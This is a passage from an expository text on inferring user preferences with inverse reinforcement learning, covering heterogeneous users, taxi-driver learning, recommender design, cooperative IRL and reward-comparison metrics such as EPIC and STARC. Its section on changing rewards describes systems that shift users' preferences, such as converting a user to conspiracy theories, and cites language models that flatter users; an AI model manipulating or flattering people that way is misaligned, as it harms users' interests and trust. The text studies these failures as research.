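Suppose the 100 visitors are 50 bargain hunters, of whom 48 sorted the list, and 50 casual visitors, of whom 25 did. The total who sorted is still 73. Calculated separately, the gap in reward between sorting and taking the first offer is log(48/2), or 3.2, for the bargain hunters and zero for the casual visitors, so the pooled estimate of 0.99 is too low for the bargain hunters and too high for the casual visitors.

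The pooled model still correctly predicts how many visitors sort on the present site, so the designer may not notice the error until the site changes. If the site added a sorting fee worth 2 units of reward, the pooled model would predict that 27 per cent of visitors would sort. In fact 44 per cent would, because 76 per cent of the bargain hunters and 12 per cent of the casual visitors would still sort.

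Opposite tastes can cancel out. If half the visitors want to be near the station and the other half want just as strongly to be far from it, the pooled weight on distance is zero, and the designer would conclude that nobody cares about location.

Pooling does less harm when people differ only slightly from a common goal. Noothigattu et al. (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each person's reward is a random perturbation of one underlying reward. They show that algorithms that match feature expectations, such as Abbeel and Ng's, find a policy approximately optimal for the underlying reward, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If visitors are split over the station, though, the underlying reward would represent indifference, which doesn't match any visitor's preference.

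Repeat visits can reveal the two groups, but a log with one visit per person can't, because 73 sorters fit one kind of visitor as well as two. If everyone sorts with probability 0.73, 53 per cent of people who visit twice will sort both times, compared with 59 per cent if there are two groups. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 100 returning visitors.

### Separate rewards for separate users

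The analyst could infer a separate reward for each user, but few users provide enough data. After ten visits by someone who sorts 73 per cent of the time, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about 1.4, so the analyst couldn't tell whether that person preferred sorting.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes several ways around this. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf estimate a reward for each trajectory but give them all a common prior, a starting guess about which rewards are likely, so a user with little data gets an estimate close to that guess. Babes and colleagues group the trajectories into clusters, with one reward per cluster. Their method, expectation maximisation, alternates between two steps:

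1. Using the current rewards, calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each cluster.
2. Fit each cluster's reward again, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging there.

Given the two groups above, the probability that a user is a bargain hunter is 66 per cent if they sort on one visit and 88 per cent if they sort on three visits out of three.

Babes and colleagues have to set the number of clusters in advance. Choi and Kim avoid this with a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each trajectory can either join an existing cluster or start a new one. Arora and Doshi note that this method works without labels showing who produced each trajectory, but the trajectories must all have the same length.

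Clustering also multiplies the computation, because each cluster has its own IRL problem. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) avoids solving every problem completely in each round. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues) needs no model of the environment. *Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta et al., 2021) uses only fixed datasets, and applies its methods to motorway drivers, Twitter users and the release of water from Lake Como.

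People in the same cluster behave alike, but they don't necessarily want the same thing. Visitors who never noticed the sort button would be grouped together and appear to dislike sorting. Some researchers therefore assume that people share a goal and differ in other ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives everyone the same reward but different discount factors. This uses the data more efficiently than fitting a reward for each person, but it still depends on having the right discount factors.

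*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that observing people of different skill can considerably narrow the set of possible rewards, as long as the analyst also observes an optimal expert and knows roughly how far the others fall short. A website's log doesn't include this measure of skill. For taxi drivers, earnings provide a measure of skill, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) treats differences in how drivers look for passengers as differences in expertise.

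### What Shenzhen's taxi drivers learned

In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues fitted a new reward every month for each driver they followed in Shenzhen. They divided the city into 1,158 cells and the day into five-minute intervals, which gave about 330,000 states. At each step, a driver looking for passengers could stay in the cell or move to one of its eight neighbours. With so many states, the transition probabilities were hard to estimate, so the researchers used relative-entropy IRL, with a baseline policy that chose every action equally often.

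The reward had ten features. Four "profile" features described the driver's routine: how often the driver visited the area, how far the area was from home, the time since the usual start of the shift, and the time until its usual end. Six "habit" features described the work: the number of pickups in the area, the average distance and duration of trips from there, the traffic, and the distances to the train station and the airport.

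From 17,877 taxis, the researchers selected the 3,000 drivers with the highest hourly earnings each month, and 2,151 drivers were in the top group in both July and December 2016. They then compared the 200 whose earnings rose most with 200 whose earnings barely changed.

Among the improving drivers, no weight changed significantly in less than three months. Over longer periods, their weights on pickups, trip duration and traffic changed significantly, but the four profile weights and the other three habit weights did not. None of the steady drivers' weights changed significantly. One improving driver, whom the researchers call John, raised his earnings from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour. His weight on busy areas rose, and his GPS traces show that he had started spending the morning rush hour where demand was highest. He also came to prefer being closer to the train station.

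The statistical evidence is modest. Ten features and five later months make 50 tests per group. At the researchers' 5 per cent threshold, two or three would be significant on average even if nothing had changed. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that a preference stayed the same.

### New goals, new skill or new beliefs?

Pan and colleagues call the weights preferences, but they attribute changes in the weights to drivers learning where to find passengers, light traffic and long trips. Their model does not represent this learning. It calculates the number of pickups in each area from all drivers' records, and in effect assumes that every driver knows that number.

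A change in beliefs can look exactly like a change in preferences. Suppose a driver always values the busier of two areas at 2 units more than the quieter one, and so heads for the one he believes is busier 88 per cent of the time. If he is right about which is busier 60 per cent of the time in July, he will drive to the busier area 58 per cent of the time, and the inferred gap in value will be 0.3. If he is right 95 per cent of the time in December, the inferred gap will be 1.7, although the true gap is 2 in both months.

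Skill is another possible explanation. A driver who became more consistent overall would appear to have larger weights on everything, because less randomness has the same effect as a larger reward. The stable profile weights are evidence against this, but drivers may still have become better at one part of the job, such as avoiding traffic. Drivers' goals may also have changed, for example if some needed more money.

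A map of demand would help new drivers at once if they lack information, but they may ignore it if they don't yet care much about finding more passengers. The GPS traces alone cannot separate these two explanations, but giving the map to only some new drivers would help to do so.

The choice of drivers adds to the difficulty. The researchers chose high earners because IRL assumes that people have already settled on a near-optimal policy. But among these they picked the drivers whose earnings rose most, who were probably still learning.

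An analyst who models how users learn may infer more about their preferences than one who watches only experts. Giles and Chan (2020) found, in some small examples, that a person who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one whose policy is fixed. For instance, a new driver who tries the airport queue once and never returns gives evidence that they dislike it, while an experienced driver may never go there.

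### Heavy use without benefit

The taxi drivers were learning about a city that stayed much the same, but a website's owner chooses what users see, and can pick things that they find hard to stop looking at. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

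Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the present item, such as a post or a video. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is what system 2 gives up by spending that time on the site.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
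- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. It then wants to leave, but system 1 keeps the user there for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs W. For a user who chooses to visit, the averages are therefore

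benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Greater moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the user looks at 10 items and gains 5. Raising p to 0.8 lengthens the session to 14 items but cuts the benefit to 1. Raising q to 0.93 instead also lengthens the session to about 14 items, but increases the benefit to about 7. A designer who sees only session lengths can't tell these changes apart, even if their only aim is to make users happy.

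If the designer kept raising p, sessions would grow to 15 items, and the user's benefit would fall to zero. If p rose further, the user would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user no benefit.

But moreish content can also be good. If v rises with moreishness as v = 1.5 + p, the benefit is greatest at p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. The longest sessions, about 24 items, again bring no benefit.

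An IRL method that models the user as a single soft-optimal decision-maker would infer that the user valued the extra items. Return visits are better evidence in the two-system model, because system 2 decides whether to come back, but they show only that the benefit is above zero.

The model is theoretical, and a platform can't observe p, q or v directly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Those experiments support the idea that heavy use can bring little benefit, but they don't show that the two systems are the reason.

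### Which self should count

Treating system 2 as the real user becomes harder when people's considered preferences also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to include such changes. Each state of mind, θ, has its own reward function, and the transition function gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state, so the system's actions can change what the user wants.

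In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates this −100, but he would rate it +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them would lose 100 at the first step and gain 100 at each later one, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. No policy is best for both the present Bob and the converted Bob, because the first would never want to see this material and the second always would.

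Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Favours changing users so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so permits even more influence |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in old preferences and make the later user miserable |
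| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop in better ways, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system with almost nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still favour influence |
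| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Under the initial-reward objective, the system gains nothing from making the user easier to please, but it can still serve the user badly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate it if he became one. A system that served the original Derek would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

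Optimising a reward now that was inferred from last year's log is close to optimising the initial-reward objective. Inferring the reward again after each redesign, as ISO does, doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, a new log would support showing him more conspiracy content.

Planning over a shorter period prevents some kinds of influence, such as converting Bob, which brings a benefit only from the third step. It can encourage others, such as clickbait, which attracts users immediately but reduces their trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead would choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead might not.

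These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they use invented people with known reward functions. Carroll and colleagues leave the study of real human data to future work. The real cases they cite are clickbait and language models that flatter users. Both fit the theory, but people can click more or give higher ratings without wanting anything different. To show that a recommender changed people's preferences, researchers could randomly assign people to different recommenders and later compare their choices in the same neutral setting. They would also have to rule out that people had only learned about new options.

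### Listeners who steer the recommender

People can change their behaviour within minutes even when their tastes probably haven't changed. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom-built music player. The researchers told half of the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study would learn about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The rest were told nothing about the algorithm. The player chose all the songs at random from the same pool.

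Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered more than listening time rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought the opposite. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings, quickly skipped 3 more songs and made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they steered algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid too many similar recommendations, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

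Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the promise of recommendations also increased use of the pause and rewind controls, which the researchers never mentioned. The promise may instead have made people pay more attention. If people were steering, we might also expect the promise to strengthen the effect of knowing what the algorithm tracked, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of that. The survey question gave examples of steering, which may have prompted more people to report it.

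In an IRL model, a listener who skips a favourite song to avoid ten more like it appears to dislike the song. The analyst could correct this by including future recommendations among the consequences of each choice, but would need to know how the listener thinks the algorithm works. Participants in the experiment responded to what the researchers had told them about it, even though the songs were random. A reward inferred under one algorithm may therefore fail to predict behaviour under another, even if the listener's tastes stay the same.

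### Teaching an assistant

People may also change their behaviour to help a system learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both can therefore benefit if the robot learns what the reward is, which gives the human a reason to teach it.

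In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

If θ is 0.49, making two staples earns the human 1.02, but the robot then infers that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, adding 45.9. Making one of each earns the human only 1, but the robot responds with 50 of each, adding 50. The human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the robot's response. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The robot should therefore interpret that choice as meaning that the two items are roughly, rather than exactly, equal in value.

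Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared such demonstrations with ones meant to teach, using a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions and a robot that learned by maximum-entropy IRL. In one illustration, an expert demonstration went straight to the best location and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration visited both good locations and gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the reward. Across the experiment, teaching demonstrations led to significantly lower regret. However, the humans were simulated by a program that knew exactly how the robot learned. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later made larger versions of the cooperative IRL game solvable and dropped the assumption that the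 human is rational, and teaching appeared in those solutions too.

The same action can have very different implications depending on whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary walker takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one-third if the person is an ordinary walker, and to zero if the person is a teacher. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher can therefore become certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

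Milli and Dragan prove that treating an ordinary user as a teacher leads to a result no better than treating a teacher as an ordinary user. The proof assumes only that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary user with a robot that expects ordinary use. It is therefore safer for a booking site to treat sessions as ordinary use by default, unless it has asked visitors to demonstrate what they want.

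They also used data from 60 people who moved around a grid, either just to earn points or also to teach another person. Assuming ordinary behaviour worked slightly better than assuming teaching, even for the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach in different ways, or not at all. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the ordinary model did.

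A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted those people's actions much better, but it didn't make the robot's inferences about what they wanted more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can even predict people's actions better than another while inferring what they want less accurately.

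## Testing an inferred reward and limiting the harm if it is wrong

A designer can test an inferred reward in three ways. The easiest is to use it to predict sessions from the same site that were not used to fit it. A harder test is to predict what visitors will do after the site changes. The hardest is to change the site and ask visitors whether they are better off. A reward that passes one test can still fail a harder one.

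### Predicting new sessions on the same site

Suppose the analyst fits a reward to 100 sessions, and it correctly predicts how many of the next 1,000 visitors sort the list. The reward and the behavioural model together then describe how people use this site, and the fit wasn't an accident of the first 100 sessions. But every other reward that fits the log equally well also passes this test, including the one with no penalty for clicks and the one that subtracts 0.5 for each click.

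Researchers often test IRL by optimising the inferred reward and watching the resulting policy in the same environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error this can miss. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the analyst infers the order A, C, B. The policy still goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unavailable, optimising the same reward leads to C, the user's last choice. A correct reward can also fail the test, because the optimisation may not find a good policy.

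### A preference model against a randomised trial

A well-known example of the second test comes from economics. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that pays poor rural families if their children attend school. The government tested it in a randomised experiment across 506 villages, with payments in 320 and none in the other 186. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated parents' preferences from families who had received no payments, predicted what the payments would do, and compared the predictions with the trial. The journal version is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

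In their model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. The couple maximises expected discounted reward until the woman is 59. Part of the reward is private and changes from year to year, as in Rust's model. The model also has three types of household with different lasting preferences, and the researchers infer the types from behaviour.

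Nobody in the data had been paid to attend school, so Todd and Wolpin used children's wages to predict how families would respond to a payment. A family that sends a 14-year-old to school gives up what the child could earn, and that amount varies with the child's age and sex and the distance to a city. How families respond to a larger loss of wages is evidence about how they would respond to a payment. A booking site could similarly learn what a pound is worth to visitors if the saving from sorting varied between searches.

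For children aged 12 to 15 in the villages with payments, predicted attendance differed from actual attendance by 0.5 percentage points for girls and 0.8 for boys. These small errors make the model look slightly more accurate than it was. Its predictions for children without payments were generally a few points too low, so by closely matching attendance with payments, it probably overestimated the effect of the payments.

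Todd and Wolpin also estimated the payments' effect by subtracting actual attendance without payments from predicted attendance with them. For girls in the treated villages, the estimate was 10.1 points, within the trial's range of 7.9 to 10.3. The predicted effect for boys was about as large, but the trial found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Chance may explain part of this error, because in a larger sample that included families with land, the effect on boys was closer to the effect on girls. The model did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

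The trial could test only the payments the government actually made, so the model was used to compare alternatives. It predicted that paying only for sixth grade and above, with larger payments and the same total cost, would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter. It also predicted that an unconditional income grant would achieve only about a fifth of the original gain and cost roughly ten times as much. These forecasts are more credible because the model passed a difficult test, but the trial didn't check them directly.

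The test was also easier than predicting the effects of many website redesigns. The payments mainly added to the reward for one action, as a coupon for sorting would, whereas a new page layout changes the transition function. Correctly predicting the effect of a coupon would therefore be weak evidence that the same reward could predict the effect of a new layout.

Todd and Wolpin give another reason to test a model against a real change. Researchers commonly revise a model until it fits the data, which makes a good fit less convincing. They cite an earlier study of a firm that offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire in 1982. A model of workers' preferences, estimated on data from before the offer, predicted departures better than a purely statistical model.

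### How many visitors the test needs

With 100 sessions, the 95 per cent interval for the value of sorting is about 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 sessions and the same split, it would narrow to between 0.95 and 1.04. But more sessions would never allow m, the value of a pound, and c, the penalty for a click, to be estimated separately.

The layout in which sorting takes one extra click instead of two can distinguish a c of 0 from a c of 0.5, because 73 per cent of visitors should sort there if c is 0 and 82 per cent if c is 0.5. The designer needs about 190 visitors to have a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when c is 0 (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it when c is 0.5 (the power). This calculation treats the old figure of 73 per cent as exact. If visitors may have changed since then, the designer should run both layouts at once, with about 360 visitors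 on each.

The designer should write down the predictions before the trial. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain a surprising result by adjusting the rationality coefficient, the share of visitors who noticed the button, or c, and the adjusted model would need a new test.

### Whether users are better off

PROGRESA raised school attendance, but attendance alone doesn't show that families thought their lives had improved. A model might correctly predict that adding a countdown timer to a booking site will increase bookings, but the timer would still be bad for users if many of them later wished they hadn't booked.

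To test this, the designer could assign visitors at random to the old or new site and ask them, after their stay, whether they would make the same booking again. Detecting an increase from 80 to 85 per cent in the share who say yes would take about 900 replies for each version. Cancellations and complaints would add evidence, especially from people who ignore the survey. The designer should also check the results separately for different kinds of visitor, because the overall figure can rise even when some of them are worse off.

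If the new site does better, it has helped users by their own later judgement. The inferred reward may still be wrong, since a wrong reward can lead to a good design by luck. Approval is also less informative when a system changes what people want, as happened with Bob and the conspiracy theories, so the designer should then ask people before their wants change as well as after.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

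When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can compare the inferred reward with it directly. However, subtracting one from the other is misleading, because potential shaping can change the reward values a lot without changing the optimal behavior. A small difference can also reverse the best action, as when the reward for sorting is 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other.

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first removes potential shaping:

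C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions the analyst draws at random. If shaping adds 5 to every action on a page, it also adds 5 to the average reward for leaving that page. The formula subtracts this average, so the 5 cancels out. The other two averages cancel shaping terms for the next page and constants in the same way.

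The analyst then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for opposite rewards. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance.

A small EPIC distance limits regret. For optimal policies, Gleave and colleagues prove that

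regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large enough that neither policy takes any step more than K times as often as the step appears in the chosen collection. With γ = 0.9, a reward of size 1, K = 10 and a distance of only 0.01, the bound is 16. If no single reward is larger than 1, the regret can't exceed 20 anyway, so the bound rules out very little. It is more useful as an explanation of what matters: the collection has to include the steps that people will take after the redesign.

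EPIC doesn't use the transition function, so its bound can cover new environments. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that this has a drawback, because the size of the reward, ‖R‖, can be large even when the user's choices barely affect the total reward. A loss that is small relative to ‖R‖ may then be most of what the user could have gained. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) instead compares the loss with the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies.

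One version of STARC replaces each reward with

E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of clicking at random. The result is the amount by which each action beats random clicking. This removes shaping, as well as differences like the one between mystery-deal prizes that have the same average. The analyst then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them.

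Take a site with three routes: the first offer, sorting, and the deal-finder that takes 8 clicks and saves £30. Rounding as before, the routes are worth 0, 1 and 1.5 if clicks cost nothing, and 0, 1 and −1 if each click costs 0.5. Subtracting the average of each set and dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives

- (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4) if clicks cost nothing
- (0, 0.5, −0.5) if each click costs 0.5.

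The absolute differences add up to 1.8 out of a maximum of 2, so the two rewards are nearly opposite on the new site. On the present site, which has only the first two routes, both rewards become (−0.5, 0.5), so the distance is 0 and the rewards are interchangeable. A designer who believed clicks carried no penalty would send visitors to the deal-finder. If each click actually carried a penalty of 0.5, those visitors would end up 2 units worse off than if they had sorted, which is the full difference between the best and worst routes.

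Skalse and colleagues prove that regret, as a share of this best-to-worst difference, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. They also prove that if the distance is large, some choice of policies produces a correspondingly large regret. In 49,152 pairs of rewards for small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. A better choice of scale raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

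STARC distances are harder to estimate on large problems. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The distance should have been 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimated distance to the reward with its sign reversed was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the candidates correctly.

Nobody can calculate the distance between an inferred reward and a real visitor's true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption, such as that every visitor saw the sort button. A designer can also compare all the plausible rewards under the proposed site's transition function. If the rewards are far apart under that function, the old log isn't enough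 to justify the change.

### Small errors in the log, large errors after optimisation

An inferred reward can be accurate on average across the logged sessions and still lead to a bad redesign. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 opens the last-minute deals page, which is worth −3 but which the analyst estimates at +5. If every other estimate is exact, the average error per session is 8/1,000, or 0.008. But a redesign that maximizes the estimated reward will send everyone to this page, raising the average error to 8. In general, if a new design makes visits to some pages up to K times as common, the average error can become up to K times as large.

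This can happen even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose 100 possible designs are all worth exactly the same as the present site, and the errors in their estimated values are independent. If the standard error is 0.225, as it is for the value of sorting in 100 sessions, the design with the highest estimate will appear about 0.56 better than the present site on average, but the designer would gain nothing by releasing it.

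Gleave and colleagues showed the effect in a simulated maze, where an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward twice, first using steps from random exploration and then using steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. They also trained new policies on each finished reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

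| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
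| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two adversarial methods had produced good policies during training, so watching those policies would not have revealed a problem with the rewards. But a new policy trained on the finished reward failed, even in the same maze, because the rewards were reasonable only along the routes the original policies took.

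The researchers designed Mirage by hand to equal the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so on random steps Mirage had a smaller distance from the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Yet a policy that optimised it did about as badly as the worst adversarial one. The mixed steps revealed the problem because they covered more of the maze. Similarly, data from a few visitors who open the deals page can correct its estimated reward before a redesign depends on it.

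### A distribution over rewards

One way to allow for such errors is to keep many possible rewards in play. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed giving every reward a probability:

P(R|log) ∝ P(R) × product over recorded steps of exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)).

P(R) is the prior, and the product is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational user with reward R would take the recorded actions. The resulting distribution is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the user is pursuing the reward rather than exploring, and that the user's policy doesn't change. A visitor who is still learning how the site works would violate both assumptions.

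The prior can represent knowledge about the task, for example by making most rewards close to zero, or by making a few states very valuable if the user probably has a specific goal. When the user is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method chooses the most probable reward under a prior that makes most rewards close to zero, so its penalty λ is equivalent to a belief the analyst held before looking at the log.

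Calculating the full posterior is usually impractical, so the researchers sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts at a random reward, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change based on how probable the new reward is relative to the current one. Over many steps, it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Each proposal could require solving the MDP again, but a small change in reward usually leaves the best policy almost unchanged, so PolicyWalk saves time by starting from the previous solution. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces another sampler, ValueWalk, and compares it with PolicyWalk on control tasks.

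The posterior correctly represents the uncertainty about clicks. Suppose the designer initially considers c = 0 and c = 0.5 equally likely, each with the matching value of m. Every logged session has the same probability under both, so they remain equally likely after a million sessions.

If the site has to send everyone through the same route, the designer can average the two rewards. Sorting is worth 1 under both rewards, while the deal-finder is worth 1.5 under one and −1 under the other, an average of 0.25, so sorting is the better choice. A designer who had picked the reward with c = 0 because it was simpler would have built the deal-finder.

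Ramachandran and Amir prove that whenever the transition function is fixed, the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected regret. This is because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value across the possible reward functions equals its value under the average reward. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their method lost less reward than Ng and Russell's. Both simulated users were imperfect, since one had not quite finished learning the task and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

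The result doesn't hold for designs that let visitors choose. If the site offers both routes and visitors take the better one, they get 1.5 when c is 0 and 1 when c is 0.5, an average of 1.25. Under the average reward, the best route is worth only 1. Averaging the rewards first therefore underestimates the benefit of giving people a choice, so it is better to calculate what visitors would get under each sampled reward and then average the results.

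### A bound on the loss

An average can hide a small chance of a large loss. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to estimate how bad a proposed policy might be:

1. Draw a large number of rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute weights add up to 1.
2. For each reward, calculate how much the proposed policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
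3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off a high percentile, going slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 independent samples, the 95th percentile would be the 950th smallest loss. For 95 per cent confidence, Brown and Niekum would use the 961st. In tests on grid navigation and simulated driving, their bounds were tighter and more accurate than a worst-case bound based on differences in features. That bound assumes a reward that puts all its weight on whichever feature differs most between the policy and the demonstrations, even if the demonstrations make such a reward very unlikely.

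The designer could set a limit and release a redesign only if the bound is below it. However, the 95 per cent confidence accounts only for the limited number of computer samples, not for the number of visitors or the accuracy of the behavioural model. If 20 visitors never saw the sort button and the model assumes they did, more samples will only produce a more precise bound for the wrong posterior.

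The percentile also does not reflect the size of losses beyond it. If there is a 96 per cent chance that c is 0 and a 4 per cent chance that it is 0.5, the deal-finder's loss at the 95th percentile is zero, even though visitors would lose 2 units if c were 0.5. The designer can also average the worst 5 per cent of losses, which here gives 1.6 units.

### What more data can and cannot improve

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly reward estimates improve with more data. They consider entropy-regularised IRL, which includes maximum-causal-entropy IRL, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, so quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the error. They also prove that no other estimator can improve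 faster, apart from logarithmic factors, when outcomes are certain and the behavioural model is right.

Their error measure multiplies each squared error by the curvature, which is how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the value being estimated. On the booking site, the curvature for the value of sorting is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. With one unknown and 100 sessions, classical large-sample theory gives a weighted squared error of about 1/100. Dividing by 0.197 and taking the square root gives 0.225, the standard error behind the interval from 0.55 to 1.44.

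Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee has to exclude directions with zero curvature, such as raising m and c together. Their results still apply when the behavioural model is wrong, but more data won't correct the error this causes, for example when visitors overlook the sort button.

Rewards inferred with neural networks have usually lacked reliable confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to calculate these intervals without knowing the exact reward, by using log π(a|s) in its place. This substitute differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies on the same site.

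A flexible model adds its own errors to the estimated probabilities, which would normally make the interval unreliable. The researchers derive a correction that removes the main effect of these errors, so the intervals are valid in large samples. The method also applies to estimates of what users would gain or lose if the site removed some of their options and they adapted.

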